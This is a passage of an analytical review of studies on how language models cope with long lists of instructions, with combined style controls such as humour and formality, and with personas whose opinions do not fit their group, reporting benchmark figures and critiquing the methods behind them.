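For GPT-4o, accumulation alone would have reduced joint success from 94% to 54%. Each instruction also became harder to follow as others were added, which lowered joint success further, to about 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at nearly the same level, but its success on each instruction fell much less, and it ended with more than twice GPT-4o's joint rate. These calculations are approximate because they use average rates, but they show why the manager can't use single-instruction scores to choose a model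 for a long list.

Failures can also be concentrated in one instruction. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for Python code under up to six style rules. Told only to keep lines to 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%. With all six rules, they complied 20% and 2% of the time. The cause may be a conflict with the rule that asks for the MIT licence notice. One line of the standard notice is 78 characters long, and making it a Python comment adds two more, which exceeds the limit. The study did not test this explanation. A model could satisfy both rules by breaking the line earlier, and GPT-4o met all six rules in 68% of answers.

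Testing every combination of rules is impractical, so Harada and colleagues tried to predict joint success from the number of instructions alone. Their logistic regression had an average error of at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for combinations not used to fit it. Predicting success on longer lists from results on shorter ones was harder. For ten instructions, a regression fitted on up to five was off by 0.15 on average, while one fitted on up to nine was off by 0.03. A company with ten rules in its system prompt therefore needs to test lists nearly that long to predict joint success accurately.

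It should also have a program check those lists where possible. As a judge, GPT-4o inflated the scores and found that joint success fell by only 0.16 between five instructions and ten, while the programs found a drop of 0.36.

### Rules that cannot get in each other's way

The collapse in compliance with the line limit is one of Kutomanov's examples of how a longer list of instructions can make the task itself harder. To separate this effect from the model's own failures, Kutomanov built a test in which adding rules doesn't make the task harder. The model receives a meaningless string of common nouns and a list of rules such as "replace 'lake' with 'stone'", and must copy the text with those replacements. No rule affects a word that another rule uses, and a program can determine the correct word for every position.

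Kutomanov then defines instruction capacity as the number of rules $m$ that solves

$$\bar{\pi}(m;\,x^0) = q,$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the expected share of correct replacements, $x^0$ means that other burdens, such as text length, are at their lowest, and $q$ is the required success rate. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the capacity at $q = 0.95$ was 37 to 38 rules. It halved to 18 or 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. The estimates rest on 2,958 requests containing 642,430 replacements.

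Success on each rule therefore falls as the list grows, even when the rules can't conflict. This is good evidence of a limit inside the model, at least for GPT-4o mini. The capacity of 37 doesn't carry over to ordinary requests, which can include much harder instructions. In Harada and colleagues' test, the larger GPT-4o followed each instruction only 85% of the time when given ten, because counting sentences or characters is much harder than swapping a noun. A model given 37 rules within its capacity can also still make mistakes, because the 95% is the success rate for each replacement rather than for the whole list.

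### Lists of dozens or hundreds of rules

System prompts can contain far more than twelve requirements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same, including a word-count range, a paragraph count and an exact closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that met every rule.

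| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no essay met every rule. Accumulation alone can't explain these falls either. Claude Sonnet 5's 94% at ten rules implies a failure rate of about 0.6% per rule. At that rate it would have met all 40 rules 77% of the time, but it did so only 24% of the time. The added rules were also mostly easier than the five fixed ones. Some of the loss must come from the task itself, since a short essay can fit only so many required words, but we can't determine how much from Eliav's design.

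Eliav presented the same rules as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and no format was reliably best. The share of rules met usually differed by no more than about two percentage points between Markdown and plain text, although Qwen 35B did nearly five points better with plain text at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a much larger gap at 40 rules, scoring 18 points lower with prose than with plain text. Some of its responses to the prose version contained fragments of its rule-checking instead of an essay.

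The position of the rules mattered at least as much, but its effect varied by model. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the share of rules that Claude Haiku 4.5 met by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's share by 8.7 points, and made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A company can therefore gain something by testing both positions on its own model, but joint success collapsed in every arrangement.

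The longest lists are in IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, which asks models to write a business report that includes every word on a list of 10 to 500. According to Kutomanov, when the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them, and most errors were omissions. As the list grew to about 150 or 200 words, models became increasingly likely to miss words near the end. Beyond that length, the errors were spread evenly across the list.

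The models also declined in different ways. GPT-4o lost accuracy quickly from the start and GPT-4.1 lost it steadily, while reasoning models such as o3 were nearly flawless up to a certain number of instructions and then deteriorated fast. Vasileva's average curve is smooth, but GPT-5.5 seems to follow the same pattern as the reasoning models. Its per-constraint rate fell by 18 points between one constraint and eight, then by 27 points between eight and twelve. So a company whose model handles its current rules well may get little warning before a few more rules cause problems.

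### Planning, correcting and retrying

Vasileva tested some common remedies, each on three models. Asking Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing made almost no difference when the answers written without a plan were allowed the same amount of output. With or without a plan, the average per-constraint success rate fell by about 5% of its value with each added constraint. GPT-5.5 reached its threshold slightly earlier with a plan.

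When the same three models checked and revised their own answers in a second pass, the weakest model improved most. Joint success rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and did not change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

For the last remedy, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each made five attempts at every request, and a request counted as met if any attempt satisfied all its constraints. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, at least one of five would succeed with probability $1-(1-p)^5$, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time would reach 83%, a gain of 53 points. The largest gains in the experiment were 22 to 24 points. The five answers almost always differed in wording, but they tended to fail on the same requests. Allowing five attempts raised the 50% threshold by one or two constraints, which is useful for a list of four but makes little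 difference for a list of twelve.

### When constraints damage the task itself

None of these scores measure whether the text serves its purpose. For example, a notice about a broken lift can be formal, brief and funny but omit which lift is broken.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this kind of damage on mathematics, questions that combine several facts, and programming. They took problems a model had already solved and extracted five constraints from each correct answer, covering its method, length, style, keywords and structure. Then they gave the model the same problems again with those constraints attached. Its earlier answers had already met the constraints, so in principle adding them should not have made it fail.

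All 21 models succeeded less often when instructions were added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving 91% of the problems on average, including 85% of the questions that combine facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% of its success in mathematics but only 51% in programming. In a separate mathematics test with 1 to 16 required keywords, eight models included more than 94% of the keywords on average, which would be near-perfect on a score that measured only instruction-following, but they solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the decline came with the first five keywords.

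But the losses overstate the effect of the constraints. Qi and colleagues kept only problems that the model had solved the first time, so any change to the prompt was likely to turn some successes into failures. As a control, they reworded the mathematics problems at greater length without adding constraints. Six models solved 94.6% of these on average, compared with 89.4% under the constraints, so rewording alone accounts for about half of the loss on mathematics. Programming, where the losses were largest, had no such control.

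Harada and colleagues found less damage in their programming test, where the share of working programs stayed fairly stable as they added style rules. Most of those rules concerned layout and naming, which a programmer can change without touching the logic, whereas Qi and colleagues also prescribed the method and structure of the solution. However, Kutomanov describes an experiment by Mittal (2026) in which a requirement on the form of the answer cut one model's score on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. The harm seems to depend on whether the constraint affects the steps that produce the answer.

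Qi and colleagues looked for a mechanism by tracking how much the models attended to the words of the constraints while solving mathematics problems. The models attended to them more in failed answers than in successful ones, and the difference grew towards the end. Too much attention to the constraints may have left too little for the problem, but the models may also attend more to their instructions when an answer is already going wrong. Telling the models to prioritise a correct solution over the constraints did not reliably help.

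## Setting degrees of several qualities without changing others

Those tests scored each constraint as met or missed. A user who asks for "mildly funny" text wants a certain degree of humour, with no change in formality or length. The model may not be able to adjust such qualities separately, because in much of the text it learned from, formal writing is also harder to read.

Instructions that set the degree of a quality can fail in two ways. The model may not follow one properly when the prompt also sets the degree of another quality, which is mainly what *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* tests. Or changing one quality may change others, which Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*.

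### Two qualities at five levels

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* covers three pairs of qualities: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 14B wrote short arguments, continued stories and turned small pieces of data into prose, with 75 inputs for each task. The prompt gave each quality a level from 0/4 (absent) to 4/4 (as strong as possible). For every input, each model wrote one text at each level of the target quality. GPT-4.1 compared the five texts in pairs, in both orders, and the researchers used these comparisons to rank them.

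The score is the correlation between the requested order and the judged order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$, then for five texts

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i^2.$$

A perfect order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.9, and random orders average 0. The table shows the scores for stories, first with only the target quality in the prompt and then with a second quality held at a fixed level. The latter scores are averaged over the second quality's five possible levels.

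| Target quality (second quality) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
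| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

The average drop is 0.26 for Llama, 0.20 for Gemma and 0.06 for Qwen, whose small loss on humour could easily be due to chance. The interference is real, but its size depends heavily on the model. Parameter count can't fully explain this difference, because Gemma is barely larger than Llama but controls humour far better.

The researchers also drew the second quality's level at random for each text. If the requested level of persuasiveness affected humour, this should disrupt the humour ranking further. In stories it made little difference: Llama's score went from 0.36 to 0.33 and Qwen's from 0.90 to 0.88. Most of Llama's loss therefore came from simply having a second quality in the prompt. Gemma showed clearer signs of one quality affecting the other when writing from data. Its persuasiveness score was 0.99 when persuasiveness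 was the only quality requested, 0.91 with humour fixed and 0.79 with humour varying.

An average over the fixed levels can also hide poor control at some of them. When Gemma wrote from data, its control of assertiveness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87 with formality at 2, 3 or 4, but fell to 0.28 with formality at 0. A company that tests each quality only near its middle settings could miss a failure like this.

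Some of the low scores have nothing to do with combining qualities. In arguments, Llama scored −0.02 for clarity when clarity was the only quality in the prompt, so it showed no control that adding politeness could reduce. Gemma scored 0.15 for clarity alone when writing from data. Developers train these models to write clearly, which may make it hard for them to produce five distinct degrees of unclear text, or the judge may not detect the differences. A low score for a pair is evidence of interference only if the model could control the quality when it was the only one in the prompt.

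As with the questionnaire correlations, a high score doesn't guarantee that the text has the right degree of each quality. In one published set of examples, Llama writes arguments for better online privacy at each level of humour. At level 0 the argument is serious. At level 1, the nearest setting to "mildly funny", it compares internet users to people wearing neon signs and technology companies to nightclub bouncers. The levels can therefore be in the right order even when the first step is far too big. With persuasiveness set to 3, even the text at humour level 0 includes a joke about living in an episode of "Big Brother" without the prize money.

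There is only weak evidence that people would rank the texts as GPT-4.1 did. Three people each checked six of its rankings and agreed with 14 of the 18 in total, counting partial agreement as half. They saw GPT-4.1's ranking before giving their opinion, and every example controlled only one quality.

### Error in the requested direction and to the side

Chang and colleagues avoided judge models by using qualities that a formula can score. Their task is rewriting: a model receives an existing text and a request such as "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal". Four scores describe each text:

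- Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade needed to read the text. It rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
- Formality depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
- Lexical diversity measures how long a text goes on before its vocabulary becomes repetitive.
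- Length is the number of words.

The researchers rescaled each score so that the middle 95% of their 8,303 source texts ran from 0 to 1. On the length scale, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509. Every text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and a request is a move from one point to another.

Write $z_0$ for the source text, $z^*$ for the target and $\hat z$ for the rewrite. The requested change is $r = z^* - z_0$ and the actual change is $m = \hat z - z_0$. The steering error is the distance by which the rewrite misses the target, $\lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$. The researchers split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

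$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\big|\,\lVert r\rVert - m\cdot r/\lVert r\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert r\rVert}, \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \frac{\big\lVert m - \frac{m\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r\big\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}.$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a fraction of the requested change. The side-effect share, which the researchers call orthogonality, is the movement perpendicular to the requested change as a fraction of the total movement.

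For example, a text's reading difficulty and formality can be written as a pair of scores. The source text is at (0.3, 0.3), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.7, 0.3). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.5). The requested change is (0.4, 0), and the actual change is (0.3, 0.2).

- The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$.
- Miscalibration is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$, because the model made three quarters of the requested change.
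- The side-effect share is $0.2/\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2} \approx 0.55$.

Here the model can reduce its error only by changing the direction of its edit, not by making the same kind of edit more strongly. The side-effect share is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, and at a fixed angle the error can't fall below the share times the length of the requested change. In the example that minimum is $0.55 \times 0.4 \approx 0.22$, which the rewrite has already reached.

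Because the share is a ratio, it can be high even when the side effect is small. A slight rewrite at (0.35, 0.35) adds only 0.05 of unwanted formality, but its share is 0.71. A model can also avoid side effects entirely by returning the text unchanged.

The side-effect share also includes uneven changes to the qualities the user asked to change. Suppose a user asks for 0.4 more of two qualities and gets 0.6 more of one and 0.2 more of the other. Miscalibration is 0, but the side-effect share is 0.45, even though no other quality changed. Most requests in the main test were for changes to three of the four qualities at once, so its "side effects" include uneven changes among those three.

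### Larger models change the amount, not the direction

The main test contains 2,048 requests, from 64 source texts with 32 targets each. Each target changed three qualities by 0.1 to 0.7 where the scale left room, and kept the fourth unchanged. The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for changes above 0.5. The scoring grouped targets and results into the same ranges, so models didn't lose marks for missing an exact number.

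Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 families. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for targets picked at random. GPT-4.1 did little better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version.

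The side-effect share hardly improved. The lowest median for any model was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the change the user asked for and the change the model made. A change in a random direction would have a median share of about 0.91 in four dimensions, so the models were clearly responding to the requests, but not accurately. Miscalibration could fall while the steering error stayed about the same because a larger model that makes bigger changes at the same angle moves further towards the target but also further off to the side.

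These results look much worse than Qwen's in the story test, but the two studies measure different things. The story test measures only whether five texts come out in the right order on the target quality. A model could get that order right every time while also making each funnier text longer and less formal, changes that the rewriting test would count as errors.

### Requests that go against the usual pattern

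When users asked Llama 3.3 70B for a text that was harder to read, without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal as well, as harder texts often are. This tendency interfered with requests that moved the two qualities in opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal. The model's median steering error was 0.535 on those requests, compared with 0.404 on requests that moved both qualities in the same direction. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models in the test also did worse when the requested changes were in opposite directions.

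This matters to the manager because the notice has to be both formal and short. Chang and colleagues give "more formal but shorter" as an example of a request that is rarer than "more formal and longer". They spread their targets evenly over the four scales so that rare requests counted as much as common ones. A test built from real conversations would mostly contain requests that follow the usual pattern, and could make a model look easier to control than it is. With an unusual persona, several such patterns may conflict.

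### Prompts, repeated attempts and training

In tests by Chang and colleagues, telling the model not to change anything else reduced side effects somewhat, but no version of their prompt eliminated them. Their standard prompt included this warning and told the model to obey even if the result sounded awkward. On Llama 3.1 8B, they also tried removing the warning, asking the model to plan its edits first, and adding concrete advice such as combining short sentences or avoiding contractions. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added the advice and removed the warning. The warning had apparently also limited the changes the user wanted.

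When Llama 3.1 8B wrote four rewrites and the researchers kept the one with the lowest steering error, the median error was 0.404, lower than any larger model achieved in one attempt. The side-effect share also fell to 0.673. The small model could therefore produce better rewrites than it usually did. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts, five doublings from four, can't have brought it below about 0.25. Retries on countable constraints also brought limited gains.

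The researchers picked the best rewrites with the same formulas they used for grading. For a mildly funny notice, the company would need a judge model or a person to pick the best rewrite, so it might gain less.

The last remedy was reinforcement learning, again on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward that rose as the steering error fell. To keep the problem simple, the researchers used only reading difficulty and formality. Each training request was to change only one of them, so any change in the other was a side effect. The table gives averages over 1,024 requests on source texts that the model had not trained on.

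| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

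Training on the whole error brought the model much closer to its targets than picking the best of 128 attempts did, and the trained model needs only one attempt. All of the improvement came from making changes closer to the right size. The average side-effect share rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text reports a fall to 0.121, but that is the figure for the best of 128 attempts.

The comparison is unfair to the trained model, though, because before training the model returned the source text word for word in 135 of the 1,024 cases, and an exact copy has no side effects. If those copies each count as 0, the average share for the texts it changed was about 0.17, slightly above the trained model's figure. The model's miscalibration before training, 0.986, was also almost exactly what it would have scored by copying every text. After training, it stopped copying and edited much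 more heavily, without producing proportionally more side effects.

The model rewarded only for avoiding side effects, which are half of the error, almost eliminated them but ended up further from the requested degree than if it had done nothing. Training a model on humour scores alone would probably cause the opposite problem, with better control of humour but larger changes in everything else.

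Chang and colleagues then gave the fully trained model requests that changed both qualities. Before training, the side-effect share was 0.216 when the two changes followed the usual pattern and 0.330 when they opposed it. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The researchers take the disappearance of this gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the two qualities more independently. But the gap closed mainly because the share rose for requests that followed the pattern, while it barely fell for requests that opposed it. The untrained model's tendency to make few edits may again have kept its share low, but either way, the smaller gap is weak evidence of better control.

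### Do the side effects come from the model or the formulas?

The scoring formulas could cause some of the apparent side effects. Changing "I know him" to "the individual is an acquaintance" replaces pronouns and verbs with nouns, which raises the formality score. It also adds syllables, which raises the reading grade. A model that made a text more formal in the most natural way could therefore appear to have changed the reading level as a side effect.

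Chang and colleagues reply that the two scores can move independently, because one depends on sentence and word length and the other on parts of speech. In one example that supports this, the models had to make a casual post about an old school friend more formal but easier to read. The untrained model raised the average word length from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables, which adds about seven school grades to the reading level. The trained model raised it to only 1.4 syllables and cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. The longer words added about 3.5 grades and the shorter sentences took off about 3.9, so the post became more formal and slightly easier to read.

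The researchers also analyzed all of the texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the test with up to 128 attempts. They predicted each score from the source text and the instruction, then examined the variation that the prediction left unexplained. Several of the four scores tended to rise together in the source texts, but many of these correlations changed sign in the unexplained variation of the rewrites. The researchers conclude, from what they call a small-scale investigation, that the model itself causes at least some of the links between qualities. This inference is reasonable, because if the formulas forced two scores to rise together, they should do so in both the source texts and the rewrites. However, the analysis doesn't show how much of any particular side effect comes from the model.

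Readers may not notice the side effects that the formulas measure. In another example, the trained model had to make a news story much more informal. It filled the story with "like", "totally" and "you know", and the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6, which counts as a side effect, though few people would find the chatty version harder to understand. To check the formulas, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two versions was more formal or harder to read. It agreed with the formulas about 73% of the time for both formality and reading difficulty, compared with 50% for guessing. Because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, the disagreements could be errors by either the model or the formulas.

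The results therefore show that models often make edits that change several scores at once when other edits were available. They don't show how large the unwanted changes would seem to tenants reading a notice. Nobody has a comparable formula for humour.

### Naming the quality that went missing

If asking for one quality weakens another, the user can try asking for both. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, using styles that developers request. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents and chose twelve common styles, including concise, expert, friendly and polite. GPT-5 mini, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3 8B then answered opening messages from real and everyday conversations, with an instruction to adopt one style or with none. Qwen 3 8B judged which answer showed more of a given style. A win rate of 50% means the instruction made no difference.

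Asking for a concise answer lowered the win rate for expertise to 25.6% and for helpfulness to 23.2%, averaged over the three models. The researchers then chose five pairs of styles with clear side effects and named both styles in the prompt. The table shows the win rates against an answer with no style instruction. The first three pairs are from Llama and the last two from Qwen.

| Requested style / style that suffered | Requested style: asked alone → with the other | Other style: not asked for → asked for |
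|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81% → 48% | 28% → 71% |
| Efficient / helpful | 53% → 39% | 29% → 95% |
| Curious / empathetic | 82% → 93% | 44% → 88% |
| Engaging / impartial | 98% → 99% | 30% → 48% |
| Polite / efficient | 70% → 98% | 44% → 64% |

Naming the second style strengthened that style in all five pairs. It weakened the first style in only two pairs, both of which involved saying less, although Cho and colleagues warn that this happens often. With "concise and expert", Llama's answers were no more concise than with no instruction. In the other three pairs, the first style held steady or became stronger. Adding a steering direction for the second style gave broadly similar results, with an even larger loss of conciseness.

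The conflict between concise and expert probably comes partly from the limits of a short text rather than from the model, since a longer answer has room for more facts, which a judge may take as expertise. A human expert limited to two sentences would face the same problem. Curiosity and empathy don't compete for space, and Llama showed both once prompted to. This suggests that the manager could add "keep it formal" when asking for more humour, and check the length of the answers.

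The instructions named styles but not degrees, so the study can't show whether a user could ask for slightly less expertise to get a slightly shorter answer. It is the closest of these experiments to current systems, but GPT-5 mini dates from 2025 and wasn't used in the tests that named two styles. None of the three studies includes a model released in 2026. Llama, Gemma and Qwen differed so much in the story test that the exact figures shouldn't be applied to newer models.

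### Sliders in place of adverbs

Even a model that could adjust each quality without affecting the others would have to guess what "slightly" means to a particular user. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built an interface that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" becomes a counter, and "add a table" becomes a switch. Moving a control changes the model's next-token probabilities as it writes, with no extra training. Hovering over a control highlights the parts of the output it influenced, so users can spot some side effects.

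The researchers report that this method gives stronger and better-calibrated control than writing a number into the prompt. In a study of twelve people, participants also came closer to a target style with the controls than with ordinary prompting. The controls gave them both a clearer interface and a different way of steering the model, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Like activation steering, the method won't work with a commercial chatbot that only returns finished text.

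## Combinations that are rare in training data

Chang and colleagues' models made larger errors on requests that went against the usual correlation between two qualities. Rarity may be the cause, but a rare request can also be hard for other reasons. It may contain more attributes than a common request, or its attributes may conflict, as when a joke needs more words than the limit allows. To find out whether rarity itself makes attributes harder to control, researchers have to compare common and rare combinations with the same number of attributes and, as far as possible, the same difficulty.

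### Why most combinations have few examples

Six attributes with five levels each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. If a company had 100,000 labelled texts spread evenly over them, it would have about six texts for each, but real texts cluster in some combinations. Suppose that 60% of texts have the usual level of any given attribute, 10% have each of the other four levels, and the attributes are independent. About 4,700 texts would then have the usual level of all six attributes. A combination with five unusual levels would have an expected 0.6 examples, and one with six would have 0.1. In total, 10,240 combinations, or about two thirds, would have an expected count below one.

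A model may not need an example of every combination. The same 100,000 texts would include about 1,000 examples of any two unusual levels together, and there are only 375 pairs of levels. Rare combinations are therefore a serious problem only if the model can't assemble them from parts it has seen.

Two attributes can rarely occur together because each is rare, or because one makes the other less likely. If 1% of texts are written in the voice of an object and 10% are formal, 0.1% would be both if the two attributes were unrelated. Formality and humour probably occur together less often than they would by chance, because writers who choose one tend to avoid the other. Only this second kind of rarity gives a model evidence that the presence of one attribute makes the other less likely.

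A model learns such patterns because they help it predict text. When a prompt describes a speaker as politically liberal, liberal opinions become more probable in what follows, which is a problem if the prompt also asks for an opinion that few liberals hold. Suppose that the model usually writes the requested opinion, but in a share $w$ of its answers it draws an opinion from those common in the group. If a proportion $p$ of the group holds the requested opinion, the success rate is

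$$(1-w) + w\,p.$$

With $w = 0.25$, the model succeeds 95% of the time when asked for an opinion that 80% of the group holds, and 80% of the time when asked for one that 20% holds. Both requests have two attributes, so the gap comes entirely from how common the opinion is in the group. The gap disappears if $w$ is 0, so a model can learn exactly which attributes go together and still write an exception on request.

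### Personas whose views do not fit their group

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, looked for this gap. They used Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to choose 60 opinions that divided liberals from conservatives, Black people from white people, or women from men. They called a persona incongruous if people in its group were less likely than others to hold its opinion, as with a liberal who supports higher military spending.

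Seven models wrote statements from each persona's point of view: GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama 2 chat models and four Tulu 2 models built on Llama 2. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite, so guessing would score 50%. Every opinion appeared with both groups, and also with a speaker whose group the prompt didn't mention. The comparison between fitting and unfitting personas therefore uses the same opinions and the same number of attributes.

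| Subject of the opinion | No group named | Group that fits | Group that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas, those whose opinion doesn't fit their group. This drop came from naming a group that didn't fit, since naming one that did made almost no difference compared with naming none. The loss was largest in politics, where a label such as "liberal" is most predictive of a person's other opinions.

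GPT-3.5 fell from 100% to 83.5% on political personas but barely changed on race or gender. Increasing model size narrowed the gap on politics from 24 points to 9 for the Tulu 2 models trained on preferences, but the gap was about 15 points for both sizes of Llama 2 chat.

This is good evidence that an unusual pairing lowers control even when the opinion itself is no harder to express. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scarcity in training data. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side, so people with mixed views are common, and nobody counted how often they appear in the training text. The score also depends only on the opinion, and the judge had to assign each response to one side, even if it was typically liberal but hardly mentioned military spending. All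 seven models are several generations old.

### Predicting unexpected survey answers

In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to better handle people with rare combinations of attributes. Their method, QuirkyMind, asks a model to predict Pew survey respondents' answers to multiple-choice questions. The description of each respondent gives only political leaning, income and economic situation, and the last is often missing.

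QuirkyMind first turns the description and question into a summary vector, which a small network converts into 32 artificial tokens that the model reads along with the text. Training then goes through a series of the respondent's questions. One objective moves the model's internal state towards the respondent's actual answer and away from the other options, and another trains the artificial tokens to make that answer more likely. Finally, the researchers train a LoRA adapter for the task. The training data excludes the respondents used for testing.

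The main comparisons were with a prompt containing only the description and a prompt that also included one question and answer. The table gives average accuracy over seven subjects. A view is unexpected if it differs from the most common answer in the person's group.

| Model and method | All views | Expected views | Unexpected views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, description only | 28.8% | 28.6% | 28.4% |
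| Llama 3.1 8B, QuirkyMind | 40.7% | 35.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, description only | 28.1% | 29.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, QuirkyMind | 37.6% | 39.8% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 8B, description only | 27.4% | 28.5% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 8B, QuirkyMind | 38.9% | 40.6% | 38.2% |

With one earlier answer in the prompt, accuracy was 30.2% for Llama, 34.5% for Qwen and 29.3% for Mistral. QuirkyMind did better than both prompts on average, though not on every subject. It didn't close the gap between expected and unexpected views, which was at most 1.7 points with the description alone and 1.5 to 3.3 points with QuirkyMind.

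Stereotyping can't explain most of these models' errors, because they did about equally badly on expected and unexpected views. A model that always gave the group's most common answer would get the expected views right and the unexpected ones wrong. Unexpected views also make up 61% of the data, which is possible because, when there are several options, fewer than half of a group may choose the most common one. If that figure counts individual answers, always choosing the group's most common answer would be right about 39% of the time, roughly as often as QuirkyMind.

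Some of the improvement may come from the models switching from one stock answer on politics to another, rather than from predicting individuals' views more accurately. With the description alone, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests that they gave nearly everyone the same answer. Mistral scored 47.2% with QuirkyMind, and two other configurations averaged 30.5%, with a spread that would fit one run at 13.8% and another at 47.2%. Politics accounts for almost five points of Mistral's average gain. Llama's average of 40.7% is also doubtful, because it includes a politics score of 48.4%, while the breakdown gives 17.9% for expected views and 12.3% for unexpected ones. With a politics score of about 14%, Llama's average would be about 36%.

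Accuracy near 40% is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can write a rare combination on request. The task is to guess an opinion that the prompt doesn't state, and people with the same politics and income give different answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured how accurately answers can be predicted from such descriptions. They compared four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a lookup table of the answers that real people with the same characteristics usually gave. On a survey of American attitudes, the models at best tied with the table. On a survey of values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 points less accurate than the table.

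Missing information explains only part of the low scores. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that models did best on questions closely tied to party allegiance. On one question about sovereignty, they reached 23.3% while a conventional statistical model reached 56.1%, so models can also fail to use available information. QuirkyMind's 40% reflects both causes, and we can't tell from it how much each contributes.

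### Does ordinary fine-tuning smooth away unusual traits?

Chu and colleagues claim that ordinary fine-tuning suppresses unusual traits in favour of general patterns. This is to be expected when the training prompt leaves out the unusual trait. For example, if seven of ten people with the same description answer yes, training rewards the model for giving yes a probability of 70% for all ten, and a model that then picks the more likely answer will be wrong about the other three. If the prompt states the unusual trait, the same objective rewards the model for expressing it.

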